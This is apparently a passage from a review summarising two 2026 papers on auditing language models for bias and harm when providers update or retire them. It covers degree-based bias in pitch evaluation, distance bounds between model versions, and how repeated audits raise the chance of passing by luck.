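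*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines this problem for companies that use someone else's model. It uses the example of an audit of how language models judge startup pitches. In one round, the models favored founders with elite degrees in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The preference was common to the whole class of models, but the specific models audited did not remain available. A general finding of bias may therefore still apply once those models are gone, but a rate measured for one of them does not. The provider decides when a model changes and can edit the documents that promise advance notice. The paper recommends that companies keep checking the models they use.

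*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies which sets of updates a developer could be allowed to make without invalidating an audit of whether the model treats groups equally. For a harm rate, one such rule is a limit on the total variation distance between the old and new versions' responses. If an audit showed that the old version's harm rate was at most 0.1%, and a comparison of the two versions only rules out distances above 5%, the new version's harm rate could be as high as 5.1%. An auditor can therefore use tests that detect a changed model with few samples to decide when to repeat the harm test, but not to replace it.

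Repeated audits, like separate tests for many kinds of harm, also give a developer more opportunities to pass by chance. If 20 successive versions each have a harm rate of exactly 1%, the probability that at least one passes a 299-response test is about 64%. Keeping that probability below 5% requires 594 clean responses per version.
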